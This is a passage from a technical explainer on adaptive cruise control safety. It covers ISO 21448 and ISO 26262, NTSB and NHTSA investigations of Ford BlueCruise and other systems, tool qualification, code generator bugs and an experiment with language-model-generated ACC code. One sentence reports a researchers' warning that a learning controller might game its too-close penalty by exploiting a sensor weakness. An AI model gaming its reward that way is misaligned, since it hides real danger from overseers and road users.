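The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Engineers find insufficiencies and triggers, which moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and then change the function so that the known scenarios are no longer hazardous. The standard groups these changes into four main kinds, which could look like this for the stationary car.

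| Kind of change | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the system | Brake if the camera confirms the radar's stationary object | The camera sees less at night |
| Restrict the function | Limit the set speed to 29 m/s, so that the filter never applies | Drivers may want to go faster |
| Hand over to the driver | Sound a warning for a stationary object in the lane | Bridges cause false warnings |
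| Address misuse | Warn drivers who look away from the road | The monitoring can miss distraction |

The team also needs to define "safe enough". Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, unlike ISO 26262, requires acceptance criteria, but mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. It does not supply a number for the criteria, but ISO suggests deriving one from accident statistics or from comparable events that drivers already cope with. For example, a team could compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind.

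A validation target is the test result that would show the criterion is met. Suppose the criterion allows one unwanted hard braking per million kilometres. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, a team that drives 3 million kilometres without one can be 95 percent confident that the system meets the criterion, because a system braking at the permitted rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing none. That probability is e⁻³. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres.

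Before release, the team evaluates the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition, which replaced a preliminary specification from 2019, added a clause on monitoring the function after customers start using it.

### A lorry cuts in

Suppose the ACC vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a lorry doing 22 m/s pulls in 25 metres ahead. The software waits to brake until most of the lorry is inside the predicted path, because otherwise it would brake for every vehicle that drifts towards the lane marking. Meanwhile, the gap closes by 8 metres every second. The last column shows the minimum steady braking that prevents a collision, ignoring brake response time.

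| Delay before the ACC reacts | Clearance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 17 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 9 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 6.4 m/s² |

After 2 seconds, the ACC has to brake harder than the 3.5 m/s² that ISO 15622 allows at this speed. The triggering condition is the lorry's slow, close cut-in, and the insufficiency is that the ACC identifies the lorry as the vehicle ahead too late.

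A Texas driver described this situation in a complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reproduced in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11692043*. The driver said that in September 2025 a flatbed lorry moved into the lane of a Ford F-150 Lightning in hands-free mode, and that the Ford kept closing in for a couple of seconds until the driver took over. Nobody has verified the account, and a single complaint can't show how often this happens.

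### The vehicle ahead swerves away

A stationary car is harder to deal with if another vehicle hides it until the last moment. The NTSB reconstructed a crash of this kind that happened in Philadelphia in March 2024. Two seconds before impact, a Mach-E was travelling at 71 mph (about 32 m/s), 64 metres from a stopped Hyundai. Its software was still tracking a different car, which had probably just swerved around the Hyundai and was now almost 5 metres to the right. The software first registered the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact.

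If the ACC had recognised the Hyundai at the two-second mark and braked immediately at 3.5 m/s², the Mach-E would still have hit it at about 24 m/s (86 km/h). Stopping in 64 metres takes about 8 m/s², which only emergency braking can provide. At the posted limit of 45 mph (20 m/s), 3.2 m/s² would have been enough. Restricting speed is therefore an effective change to the function, because the ACC can manage some triggering conditions at low speed that it can't manage at higher speeds.

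Published tests cover only part of this problem. The NTSB notes that the European consumer programme Euro NCAP tests ACC with a vehicle that comes into view 2 or 3 seconds before a collision. But that vehicle is moving, and the test car drives at no more than 90 km/h.

### An overpass looks like an obstacle

The opposite hazard is braking for something that is not in the way. Where a road dips before a bridge, the radar beam can point at the steel above the lane. ISO gives a similar example of automatic emergency braking that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the inaccurate perception.

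A designer can reduce one hazard by accepting more of the other. In an example with invented figures, a million cars each pass 5,000 bridges and large signs a year and encounter a stopped vehicle in their lane once every ten years.

| Setting | Objects braked for by mistake | Stopped vehicles missed | Unwanted braking per year | Missed vehicles per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
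| Cautious | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 | 500 | 20,000 |

Bridges are common, so a system that mistakes even a very small share of them for obstacles will often brake when it shouldn't. A designer who expects the driver to handle stopped vehicles will prefer a setting that brakes less readily. That choice is sound only if drivers know that the system may not brake for a stopped vehicle and are watching the road.

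### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, combines ACC with automatic steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. A similar crash in Philadelphia eight days later killed two people. In both cases, a car in front swerved around the stopped vehicle just before the collision, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

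NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the driver had an estimated blood alcohol content of 0.14 to 0.19 percent, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph above the limit in a work zone. For San Antonio, NTSB also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause.

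The driver monitoring had insufficiencies of the kind ISO 21448 describes. It warned drivers after they had looked away for 5 seconds, during which a car at 74.7 mph travels 167 metres, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. In Philadelphia, it recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds, although a camera image appears to show a phone in front of her.

Emergency braking did not make up for the ACC's limitations. In Philadelphia, the camera detected no threat, and the software's confidence in the combined camera and radar data was too low to trigger braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle in these conditions. The owner's manual warned that ACC was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

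The crashes prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in April 2024, which it upgraded in January 2025. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (NHTSA, 2025) puts the cut-off at 62 mph rather than 65. Across a wider group of about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles with similar systems, the agency found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash. Many owners said the ACC had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they or the emergency braking system had to brake hard. NHTSA concluded that the systems' limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor. The agency was still gathering evidence from Ford in June 2025, when it sent the company *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

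In March 2026, NTSB (2026) called for stronger federal standards, better driver monitoring and changes to BlueCruise. In its full report, the agency asks Ford to require that emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and asks the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what a system can do.

A US rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 addresses part of the danger by setting requirements for automatic emergency braking. From September 2029, emergency braking on most new cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph. NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In one study it cites, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury was 76 percent for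 an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

### Other investigations and recalls

Openpilot is also under investigation for crashes into stopped vehicles. NHTSA opened the case in September 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Openpilot's two main safety requirements concern driver override and sudden changes of trajectory, so its safety microcontroller could have met both in each of these crashes.

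Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA upgraded an investigation into crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Fog is a typical triggering condition. The article mainly covers a fatal crash in Texas. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed, so a driver's account alone is weak evidence of what the software did.

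Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped from the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether a component failed, the software stopped the car for an obstacle that wasn't there, or something else happened.

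Rivian recalled its 2025 R1T and R1S vehicles because their hands-free software might fail to identify the vehicle ahead, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2025). In *ADAS OTA 2025.18.30*, Rivian attributes the incident behind the recall to a "functional limitation due to a misclassification at a very low speed" and also declares a safety defect. The remedy was a software update. The legal term "defect" can thus cover a limit of the intended function as well as a fault.

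The largest investigations of unexpected braking concern Honda's emergency braking, not its ACC. Local 10's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024) reports 1,294 complaints from CR-V and Accord owners who said the car had braked with nothing in its path. NHTSA upgraded that case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it can seek a recall. In 2025, NHTSA opened a similar analysis of the Insight and Passport (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). Neither opening document establishes whether a fault or a limit of the sensors caused the braking.

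| Case | Vehicles | Reported harm | Fault or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise, stationary vehicles | 129,222 | 4 crashes, 3 deaths | Limit that Ford designed in | NHTSA |
| openpilot, stopped vehicles | Not stated | 5 crashes, 3 deaths, 11 injuries | Not established | Lambert |
| Tesla, poor visibility | 3.2 million | Crashes, number not stated | Probably a limit | Condon |
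| Rivian, vehicle ahead not identified | 24,214 | One incident | Limit, by Rivian's account | NHTSA, Rivian |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, unexpected braking | Nearly 3 million | 47 crashes, 112 injuries | Not established | Local 10 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, unexpected braking | 295,125 | 3 crashes, 8 injuries | Not established | NHTSA |

These counts cannot be used to compare accident rates, because they do not include the distance driven with each system on, and because owners are more likely to report a frightening event than a harmless one.

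### Perception learned from data

Many ACC systems use a neural network to recognise vehicles in camera images. Developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a vehicle looks like. Salay and colleagues identified five ways in which this approach does not fit ISO 26262. One is the mismatch with the coding and testing methods that the standard recommends, described in the section on Part 6. To resolve it, they suggested that the standard state the purpose of each method, because a purpose such as "make the implementation easier to understand" could apply to a network as well as to code.

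The most serious mismatch is that the V-model assumes engineers can describe a component's behaviour completely and check each step against that description, whereas a training set can only give examples. Salay and colleagues argue that some categories, such as pedestrians, may be impossible to specify fully. Vehicles pose the same difficulty, since the category has to include a lorry on its side and a car on a trailer, but not a picture of a car on a billboard.

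Partial specifications can still help. Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any "pedestrian" taller than 9 feet. An ACC could similarly reject any "vehicle" whose lowest edge is at least 4 metres above the road, which would rule out many overpasses.

Machine learning also introduces a kind of fault that ordinary software does not have, such as a training set without overturned lorries. The effect is still a wrong output for some input, as with an ordinary software fault. A trained network also makes some errors even when its developers have made no identifiable mistake. ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, so a missed lorry can fall under that standard even if the program running the network has no faults.

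If one network does everything from camera image to braking command, there are no separate units to test, and retraining with slightly different data can completely rearrange the internal structure. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs. They also warned of new hazards. Drivers may overestimate a capable system and stop paying attention. A network that learns by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close, might learn to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in the sensor so that it doesn't register the short distance.

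Error rates from image tests can be misleading because a network's errors on consecutive images of the same vehicle may not be independent. Suppose a network misses 1 in 1,000 images of stopped vehicles. It may still miss a white lorry against a bright sky in ten consecutive images, though the chance of this would be negligible if the errors were independent. The team therefore has to count encounters instead of images. To show with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

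Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for high ASILs. They proposed using several recognisers with different models and training sets, or a conventional program that restricts the network to safe actions, much like the limiter described earlier.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the trained component from those of the vehicle, and specify, verify and maintain the data they use. For an ACC, the data might have to include stated proportions of examples showing stopped lorries at night, in rain and partly hidden by other cars. Performance requirements might then set a maximum miss rate for each of these groups, because a good average can conceal a poor result at night.

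ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an assurance argument that links these requirements, the data and the test results to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. It requires monitoring once the cars are on the road. It does not set a universal error rate. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary ISO document. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS and became a full standard three years later.

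### How much anyone can know about unknown scenarios

The obvious objection to ISO 21448 is that nobody can put a limit on scenarios that nobody has thought of. A team can list a thousand triggering conditions and still overlook the one that kills someone, so a long list is weak evidence that little is missing.

Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often new kinds of triggering condition will appear, based on the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose test cars drive a million kilometres and engineers record 40 kinds, 12 of them only once. The method then predicts about 12 new kinds in the next million kilometres. If further driving brings that estimate down to 1, the engineers have evidence that area 3 is shrinking, although they cannot say what remains in it.

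This estimates how often new triggers appear, but not how dangerous they are. It also assumes that future traffic resembles the test drives and that the engineers notice each trigger when it occurs. Test drives can easily miss a rare trigger. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million kilometres has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in a test of 3 million kilometres.

Ploeg and colleagues propose generating new test scenarios from recorded driving data. They break the recorded traffic into events such as a lane change, estimate how speeds and distances vary, and sample from these distributions, with extra samples from the dangerous extremes. This method can produce a cut-in closer than any on record, but not a kind of event that nobody has recorded or described, such as a mattress falling from a roof rack.

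Their other safeguard is monitoring after release. Developers upload driving data almost in real time, authorities watch for problems, and new scenarios go into the database for later tests. A fleet is far better than a test programme at finding rare triggers. If 100,000 cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year with the ACC on, a trigger that occurs once in 100 million kilometres will appear about 15 times a year. But customers and other road users are exposed to the trigger before anyone knows it exists.

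Monitoring also has to work in practice. Rivian's recall shows that one incident can lead to an update for thousands of cars. But Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from NTSB's investigators. Of the 17 incidents Ford had reported to NHTSA around that time, it had learned of only one through the cars' own data connection.

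Waiting for crashes is a slow way to learn about these hazards. An ACC that discards a stopped car records no fault, but a carmaker could look for such cases by searching its fleet data for moments when the driver brakes hard while the ACC is requesting no braking. Many of the 2,004 Ford reports without a crash describe events of this kind.

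## Trusting the tools that generate code from models

In model-based development, engineers draw the ACC controller as a block diagram and simulate it, and a code generator translates the diagram into C. An error in the generator, like a programmer's mistake, can put the same fault into every car. Part 8 of ISO 26262 therefore has rules on how far a team may rely on its tools.

### From diagram to code

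The simple controller from the first section takes about seven blocks. One multiplies the car's speed by the time gap, and another subtracts the result from the clearance. A third subtracts the car's speed from the speed of the vehicle ahead. Two more blocks multiply the differences by k₁ and k₂, a sum block adds the products, and a limit block caps the result at 2 m/s². In Simulink, which the software company MathWorks sells, the engineer can connect this diagram to a simulated car and see whether the car keeps its distance. The code generator then turns the blocks into C statements.

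The application, which engineers usually model, makes up 60 to 90 percent of the embedded software, according to Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for users of the rival modelling tool SCADE. Programmers still write the hardware drivers by hand. MathWorks quotes a customer who estimated that one project would have taken at least 30 percent longer without models, but a testimonial on a supplier's website is weak evidence of how much time models usually save.

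Much of the checking moves from the code to the model. The swapped sign from the first section, for example, appears in the model as a minus instead of a plus at one input of the sum block. A reviewer can see it in the diagram, and a simulation can reveal it before any C code exists. The table summarises the checks in Ansys' example of such a workflow.

| Level | Checks |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Review against the technical safety concept and system design |
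| Model | Review, modelling guidelines, simulated tests based on the requirements, model coverage |
| Source code | Comparison with the model, coding rules such as MISRA C, code coverage |
| Compiled program | Tests on an office computer and on the target processor |

People still have to write the requirements, review the model and work out the expected test results. They also have to check settings that the diagram may not show. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (Ishii, Tomita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a block that multiplies 127 by 2 using 8-bit integers. The result is −2 or 127, depending on one setting.

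The same setting affects the limiter, the small program that blocks dangerous acceleration commands. In the earlier example, it calculated a required clearance of 60,000 millimetres with 16-bit numbers and got −5,536. With the other setting it gets 32,767, the largest value the 16-bit format can hold, so it intervenes only when the clearance falls below 32.8 metres instead of 60. The program can therefore be dangerous with either setting, even if the generator translates it correctly.

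### Tool impact, error detection and confidence level

For every tool, the team documents what it uses the tool for and rates each use for tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD).

A use of a tool has tool impact TI1 if a malfunction can neither introduce an error into the safety-related software nor let one go undetected. Otherwise it is TI2. A program for drawing the project schedule would normally be TI1. A code generator is TI2 because it can insert an error, and a test tool is TI2 because it can pass code that should have failed.

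The TD class expresses how confident the team is that it would prevent or detect such a malfunction. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3. The team can count checks inside the tool as well as later reviews and tests. The classes have no numerical limits, so two teams may rate the same tests differently.

Together, the two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL), which expresses how much confidence the team needs in the tool itself.

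| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team needs separate evidence that the tool is suitable. If the team uses one tool in several ways, the highest TCL among those uses applies.

### Rating a code generator and a compiler

The following example applies these rules to a limiter with ASIL C.

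| Tool and use | Impact | Detection | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator, output fully tested | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | None |
| Same generator, output tests dropped | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required |
| Compiler, with tests on the target processor | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |

If the team reviews the generated code, compares its results with the model's and runs all the tests on the target processor, it can argue that it would very probably notice an error introduced by the generator. Without these checks, an error could reach the car unnoticed, so the tool confidence level rises to TCL3 even though the generator is unchanged.

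*Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, by Conrad, Munier and Rauch, describes how MathWorks applied this reasoning to its own code generator. The certification company TÜV SÜD accepted TCL1 for the generator when used with all the checks MathWorks recommended, and TCL2 when used with a suitable subset. Conrad, Munier and Rauch worked for the two companies. Their paper applies a 2009 draft of the standard, whose classes had different names, but the result agrees with the final table.

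The compiler's rating is more debatable. Tests on the target processor run the compiled program, so they would reveal many compiler errors. But test tools often measure coverage by inserting extra statements that record which parts of the code have run, so the compiler translates a slightly different program from the one that goes into the car. A team that also ran its tests on the unmodified program could argue for TD1.

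Adding checks is often easier than qualifying a tool. In TÜV SÜD's slides *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, an example tool drops from TCL3 to TCL1 solely because the team detects its errors better. The lower level then depends on those checks, so if the team skips some of them to meet a deadline, it has to classify the tool again.

The checks may also depend on other tools. Conrad, Sandmann and Munier point out in *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (2011) that the team must consider this dependency when it rates a tool that verifies another tool's output. Ishii and colleagues tested Simulink Design Verifier, MathWorks' tool for proving properties of models. They combined settings and inputs for ten types of block and compared the tool's results with the simulator's, bit by bit. The 2020 version passed 94 percent of the tests and the 2025 version passed 96 percent. Some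 of the failures were timeouts or error messages, which are less dangerous than a wrong proof because the user notices them.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

Part 8 lists four qualification methods. As in Part 6, "++" means highly recommended and "+" recommended. The TCL3 ratings are from the 2018 edition, as reproduced by Ansys, and the TCL2 ratings are from TÜV SÜD's slides on the first edition.

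| Method | TCL2, ASIL A to C | TCL2, ASIL D | TCL3, ASIL A and B | TCL3, ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ |

The team must choose at least one method and should prefer those marked "++". For the compiler at TCL2 and ASIL C, it could therefore rely on confidence from use. This requires enough data from earlier projects with the same purpose and comparable conditions, an unchanged tool specification and a systematic record of known errors. TÜV SÜD notes that tools often change and that projects use them differently, which makes such data hard to transfer. Data about a language model is even harder to transfer because the model may answer differently each time.

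Evaluating the development process requires an audit of the supplier and another for new versions. Validation means testing the tool against its own requirements, including how it reacts to abnormal conditions. The tests have to match the way the team uses the tool. A test suite that never multiplies two 16-bit numbers would provide little evidence that the tool generates the limiter's code correctly.

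No safety standard fully fits the development of tools, so suppliers who choose the fourth method select the relevant requirements from one. According to the slides, from about 2013, no supplier had yet developed an automotive tool in full compliance with ISO 26262. Ansys later obtained a TCL3 qualification up to ASIL D for its SCADE code generator, according to a promotional paper published by Embedded Computing Design. With such a generator, a team can justify dropping some checks of the source code against the model. The team still has to test the compiled program, because the qualification does not cover the compiler.

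### Back-to-back testing

In a back-to-back test, engineers feed the same inputs to the model and to the generated code and compare the outputs. According to MathWorks, ISO 26262 highly recommends this test at ASIL C and D. The code can first run on an office computer. A processor-in-the-loop test runs it on the target processor, which can also expose compiler errors.

The outputs of the model and the generated code rarely match to the last digit. Models usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, while the code may use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. The team therefore sets a tolerance for the difference, such as 0.1 percent.

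Suppose the ACC calculates the time gap by multiplying the clearance by 1 ÷ speed, and the code stores 1 ÷ speed in steps of 1/256. At 30 m/s the exact value is about 8.53/256, which the code rounds to 9/256. With a clearance of 24 metres, the model calculates a time gap of 0.8 seconds, but the code calculates 24 × 9/256 = 0.844 seconds. The difference is 5.5 percent, so the test fails.

With this error, if the driver selects a 0.8-second gap, the ACC vehicle would close to a clearance of 22.8 metres, which the code calculates as 0.8 seconds. ISO 15622 requires at least 24 metres at that speed.

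A mismatch shows that the model and the code differ but not why, so an engineer has to find the cause. In this case, the generator correctly applied the number format the engineer chose, but the format is too coarse. With steps of 1/65,536, the difference falls to 0.02 percent and the test passes. Widening the tolerance to 10 percent would also make the test pass, but the car would still follow too closely. In other cases, the cause could be a bug in the generator or compiler, or a mistake in the test, such as comparing outputs from different time steps.

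The choice of inputs also matters. At 32 m/s, 1 ÷ speed is exactly 8/256, so the coarse format causes no error. A team that tested only at this speed would see perfect agreement.

A back-to-back test cannot find an error that is already in the model. If the engineer swaps the sign in the diagram, the model and the code both calculate an acceleration of 1.1 m/s² when the car should brake at 2.1 m/s². The outputs match, so the test passes. The team needs tests based on the requirements to find this mistake.

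### Faults found in generators and compilers

In *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues looked for generator errors using random models of 100 blocks each. They grouped some blocks into a subsystem, which should change how the generator arranges the code but not what the code calculates. They compared the code from the original and regrouped models. In two weeks of testing the 2022 release, they found 102 differences in output, and Simulink engineers confirmed 11 bugs.

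For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ran a simpler test that checked each random model against its own generated code. This test found 60 differences in 1,248 models. It resembles the back-to-back test that an ACC team would run, so the result suggests that such tests find generator errors but can miss some that appear when the same blocks are arranged differently.

Some of the confirmed bugs are irrelevant to an ACC, such as one that affects the sine of extremely large numbers like 1.74 × 10¹⁷. Others are easier to imagine in a car, such as one where the generated code lost the data passing through a block that reverses a number's sign. In another, a block that tracks minimum and maximum values mishandled "not a number", the special value that results from dividing zero by zero. An ACC could produce that value at standstill if the radar reported a clearance of zero and the software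 divided it by the car's speed to calculate a time gap.

Suppliers also publish lists of bugs in their own tools. MathWorks' *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease*, updated in August 2026, lists 15 fixes for Embedded Coder, its production code generator. Eleven concern code that might be incorrect, wrong numerical results or differences from the simulation. One bug could affect models with two connected subsystems that are never active at the same time. An ACC model with separate subsystems for speed control and following control could have this structure.

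The fixes for other MathWorks tools include one for an "incorrect cancelation of negative factor from inequality". The list gives no details, but cancelling a negative factor without reversing the inequality would turn "the vehicle ahead is slower" into "the vehicle ahead is faster", much like the swapped sign. A feature meant to make code comply with MISRA rules had a bug that produced wrong code. A bug in Simulink Design Verifier, a checking tool, made it ignore possible integer overflows in one type of block, so it could have missed the kind of error that affected the limiter.

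Compilers have similar problems. According to *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (2025), *CSmith*, a program that writes random C code, produced 1,235 programs that triggered a total of 29 distinct bugs in version 4.3.0 of the widely used compiler GCC. That version dates from 2008, but *SimP* (2026) reports that modern compilers, including GCC, still have correctness bugs. A typical sign is that a program behaves differently when the compiler optimises it more aggressively. If a team tests the limiter without optimisation and then turns optimisation on for production, it has therefore not tested the program that goes into the car.

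A small program can trigger a compiler bug. Once researchers remove everything irrelevant, the programs that expose bugs in the compilers GCC and LLVM average about 30 lines, roughly the size a simple limiter might be. But random programs contain combinations that few engineers would write, and none of these counts measures how often a bug affects a real car.

### What a supplier's kit or certificate covers

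Few ACC teams could qualify a commercial code generator from scratch, so suppliers do much of the work in advance. MathWorks sells a certification kit. According to the company's *Qualification of Embedded Coder and AUTOSAR Blockset*, the kit contains descriptions of typical uses, recommended workflows, ways to reduce the effect of tool errors, and test suites. TÜV SÜD audits MathWorks' development and quality processes every year. A footnote in MathWorks' *Products Supported by IEC Certification Kit* states that the company does not develop the tools under a process certified to IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262. Conrad, Sandmann and Munier explain that the qualification is instead based on evaluation and validation.

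The team using the generator has to check that the supplier's assumptions fit the project, complete the documents and follow the recommended workflow. If the team uses the generator differently, it has to classify it again. The supplier's qualification remains valid if the new confidence level is no higher than the one the supplier assumed. The level may rise if, for example, the team skips back-to-back tests that the supplier's kit assumes, and the kit may then no longer be enough.

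Certificates for compilers have similar limits. TÜV NORD's *Certificate TASKING SmartCode v10.4r1* (2026) covers a set of compilers and related tools for a family of vehicle processors, up to ASIL D and TCL3. It is valid until January 2031, but only for builds of the named version from a stated number upwards. It records the result of an examination and does not guarantee that the compiler has no bugs. The ACC team still has to use a covered version, follow the manual and check whether newly published bugs affect its code.

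MathWorks' list of supported products covers Embedded Coder for ISO 26262 only up to release R2026a, but the 11 fixes described above are in the prerelease of R2026b. A team that wants the fixes before the kit covers R2026b has to qualify that release itself. If it stays on R2026a, it has to find out which bugs could affect its model and either avoid the blocks and settings that trigger them or show that its tests would catch the wrong code.

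## Adaptive cruise control code written by language models

A language model can write ACC software from instructions in ordinary text. MISRA (2025) compares a conventional code generator to a compiler, because both translate a program into a lower-level form. Instructions for a language model are usually less complete than a program, so the model has to fill in the missing details, and it may do so differently each time.

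### An experiment with a small local model

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Sven Kirchner and Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich had a language model write an ACC function in C++. Because automotive data is often confidential, they wanted a model that could run on a company's own computers. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), and ran it on a desktop computer with two graphics cards. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model scores 88.4 percent, close to the 90.2 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On McEval, which covers 40 programming languages, it scores 60.3 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4o.

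The specification has two parts. The first, in JSON, defines the function's inputs and outputs and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. The second, in YAML, describes how the whole system should behave.

The generated code must then pass four automatic checks. If it fails one, the model receives the error and tries again. For the unit tests, Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of each failure so the model could not tailor its code to individual tests. The table gives the average number of attempts over three independent runs.

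| Check | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Structure: the main function has the right name and place | 2 |
| Compilation | 2 |
| Static analysis, including MISRA rules | 4.3 |
| Unit tests | 8 |
| Total | 16.3 |

Code that passed then ran in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network recognised vehicles in simulated camera images, and a depth camera supplied the distance. A separate monitoring program took the true positions from the simulator and compared the car's behaviour with the specification. The vehicle ahead behaved differently in each test, again to prevent code tailored to the test. In all three runs, the ACC vehicle stayed about 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead, mostly between 8 and 12, and never braked harder than 5 m/s².

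The experiment shows that even a small model given automatic feedback can produce ACC code that compiles and follows a simulated car. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate. Passing the unit tests is also weaker evidence than it would be if the code had passed on the first attempt, because the model kept changing the code until it passed. Passing a second set of tests, on which the model never received feedback, would be more convincing.

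### Testing the compliance claim

According to the abstract of Kirchner and Knoll's *Generating Automotive Code*, their framework generates code "while ensuring compliance with safety-critical requirements". They took the minimum clearance formula from ISO 15622 and added a following distance of 10 metres, which they call an optimal balance between safety and comfort. The two requirements conflict at higher speeds.

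| Speed | Time gap at 10 m | Clearance needed for 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1 s | 8 m |
| 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 0.8 s | 10 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.5 s | 16 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 0.33 s | 24 m |

A car that keeps 10 metres behind another breaks the ISO 15622 rule at speeds above 12.5 m/s. The paper plots distance and acceleration but not speed, so readers cannot tell whether the simulated cars exceeded this speed. ISO 15622 also requires a time-gap setting of at least 1.5 seconds for speeds above 8 m/s, and 10 metres is only 1.25 seconds at 8 m/s. At 30 m/s with a 10-metre gap, the ACC vehicle would hit a vehicle ahead that braked at just 3.5 m/s², even if it braked equally hard half a second later. It would need a 15-metre gap to avoid the collision.

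The limit of 5 m/s² applies to both braking and acceleration, at every speed. It matches ISO 15622 only for braking below 5 m/s. At motorway speed, the standard allows an ACC to brake at up to 3.5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so the paper's limit allows two and a half times as much acceleration as the standard. Kirchner and Knoll set no limit on how quickly braking may build up, and they describe the acceleration of all three versions as oscillating.

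These discrepancies came from the numbers Kirchner and Knoll put into the specification, not from the language model. The checks confirmed that the code complied with those numbers. Thomas and Wagner (2026) point out in *Culture Clashes* that coding models have improved quickly since 2025. A current model would probably need far fewer than 16 attempts, but the car would still follow at 10 metres unless the model flagged the conflict.

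Kirchner and Knoll cite ISO 26262 as the standard for functional safety. A project claiming to comply with it would need much more evidence than they report.

| Not reported | Why it matters for this ACC |
|---|---|
| HARA, safety goals and ASIL | They determine which accidents the software must prevent and how strict the other steps have to be |
| Safe state and time limit | The neural network may lose the vehicle ahead, or the distance may freeze |
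| Links from requirements to tests | Nobody can tell which requirement has no test |
| Structural coverage | The unit tests may have run only part of the code |
| Fault injection | The simulation used working sensors |
| Tests on the target processor | A desktop computer may calculate differently from a car's controller |
| Evaluation of the tools | The model, the static analyser or the compiler could each introduce or miss an error |

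The MISRA check is also not entirely clear, because the paper cites the 2012 edition of MISRA C but the generated code is C++, which has its own MISRA guidelines. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical proof, more complex requirements and tests in real cars to future work. A claim to ensure compliance requires all this evidence, even though an academic demonstration does not.

### Rule violations in generated and human code

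In October 2026, a team from Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO published a study based on production code. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's software, each with its documentation, requirements and any diagram of its intended behaviour. They set aside 822 for evaluation. Language models had to write each function from this information, and a checker counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR.

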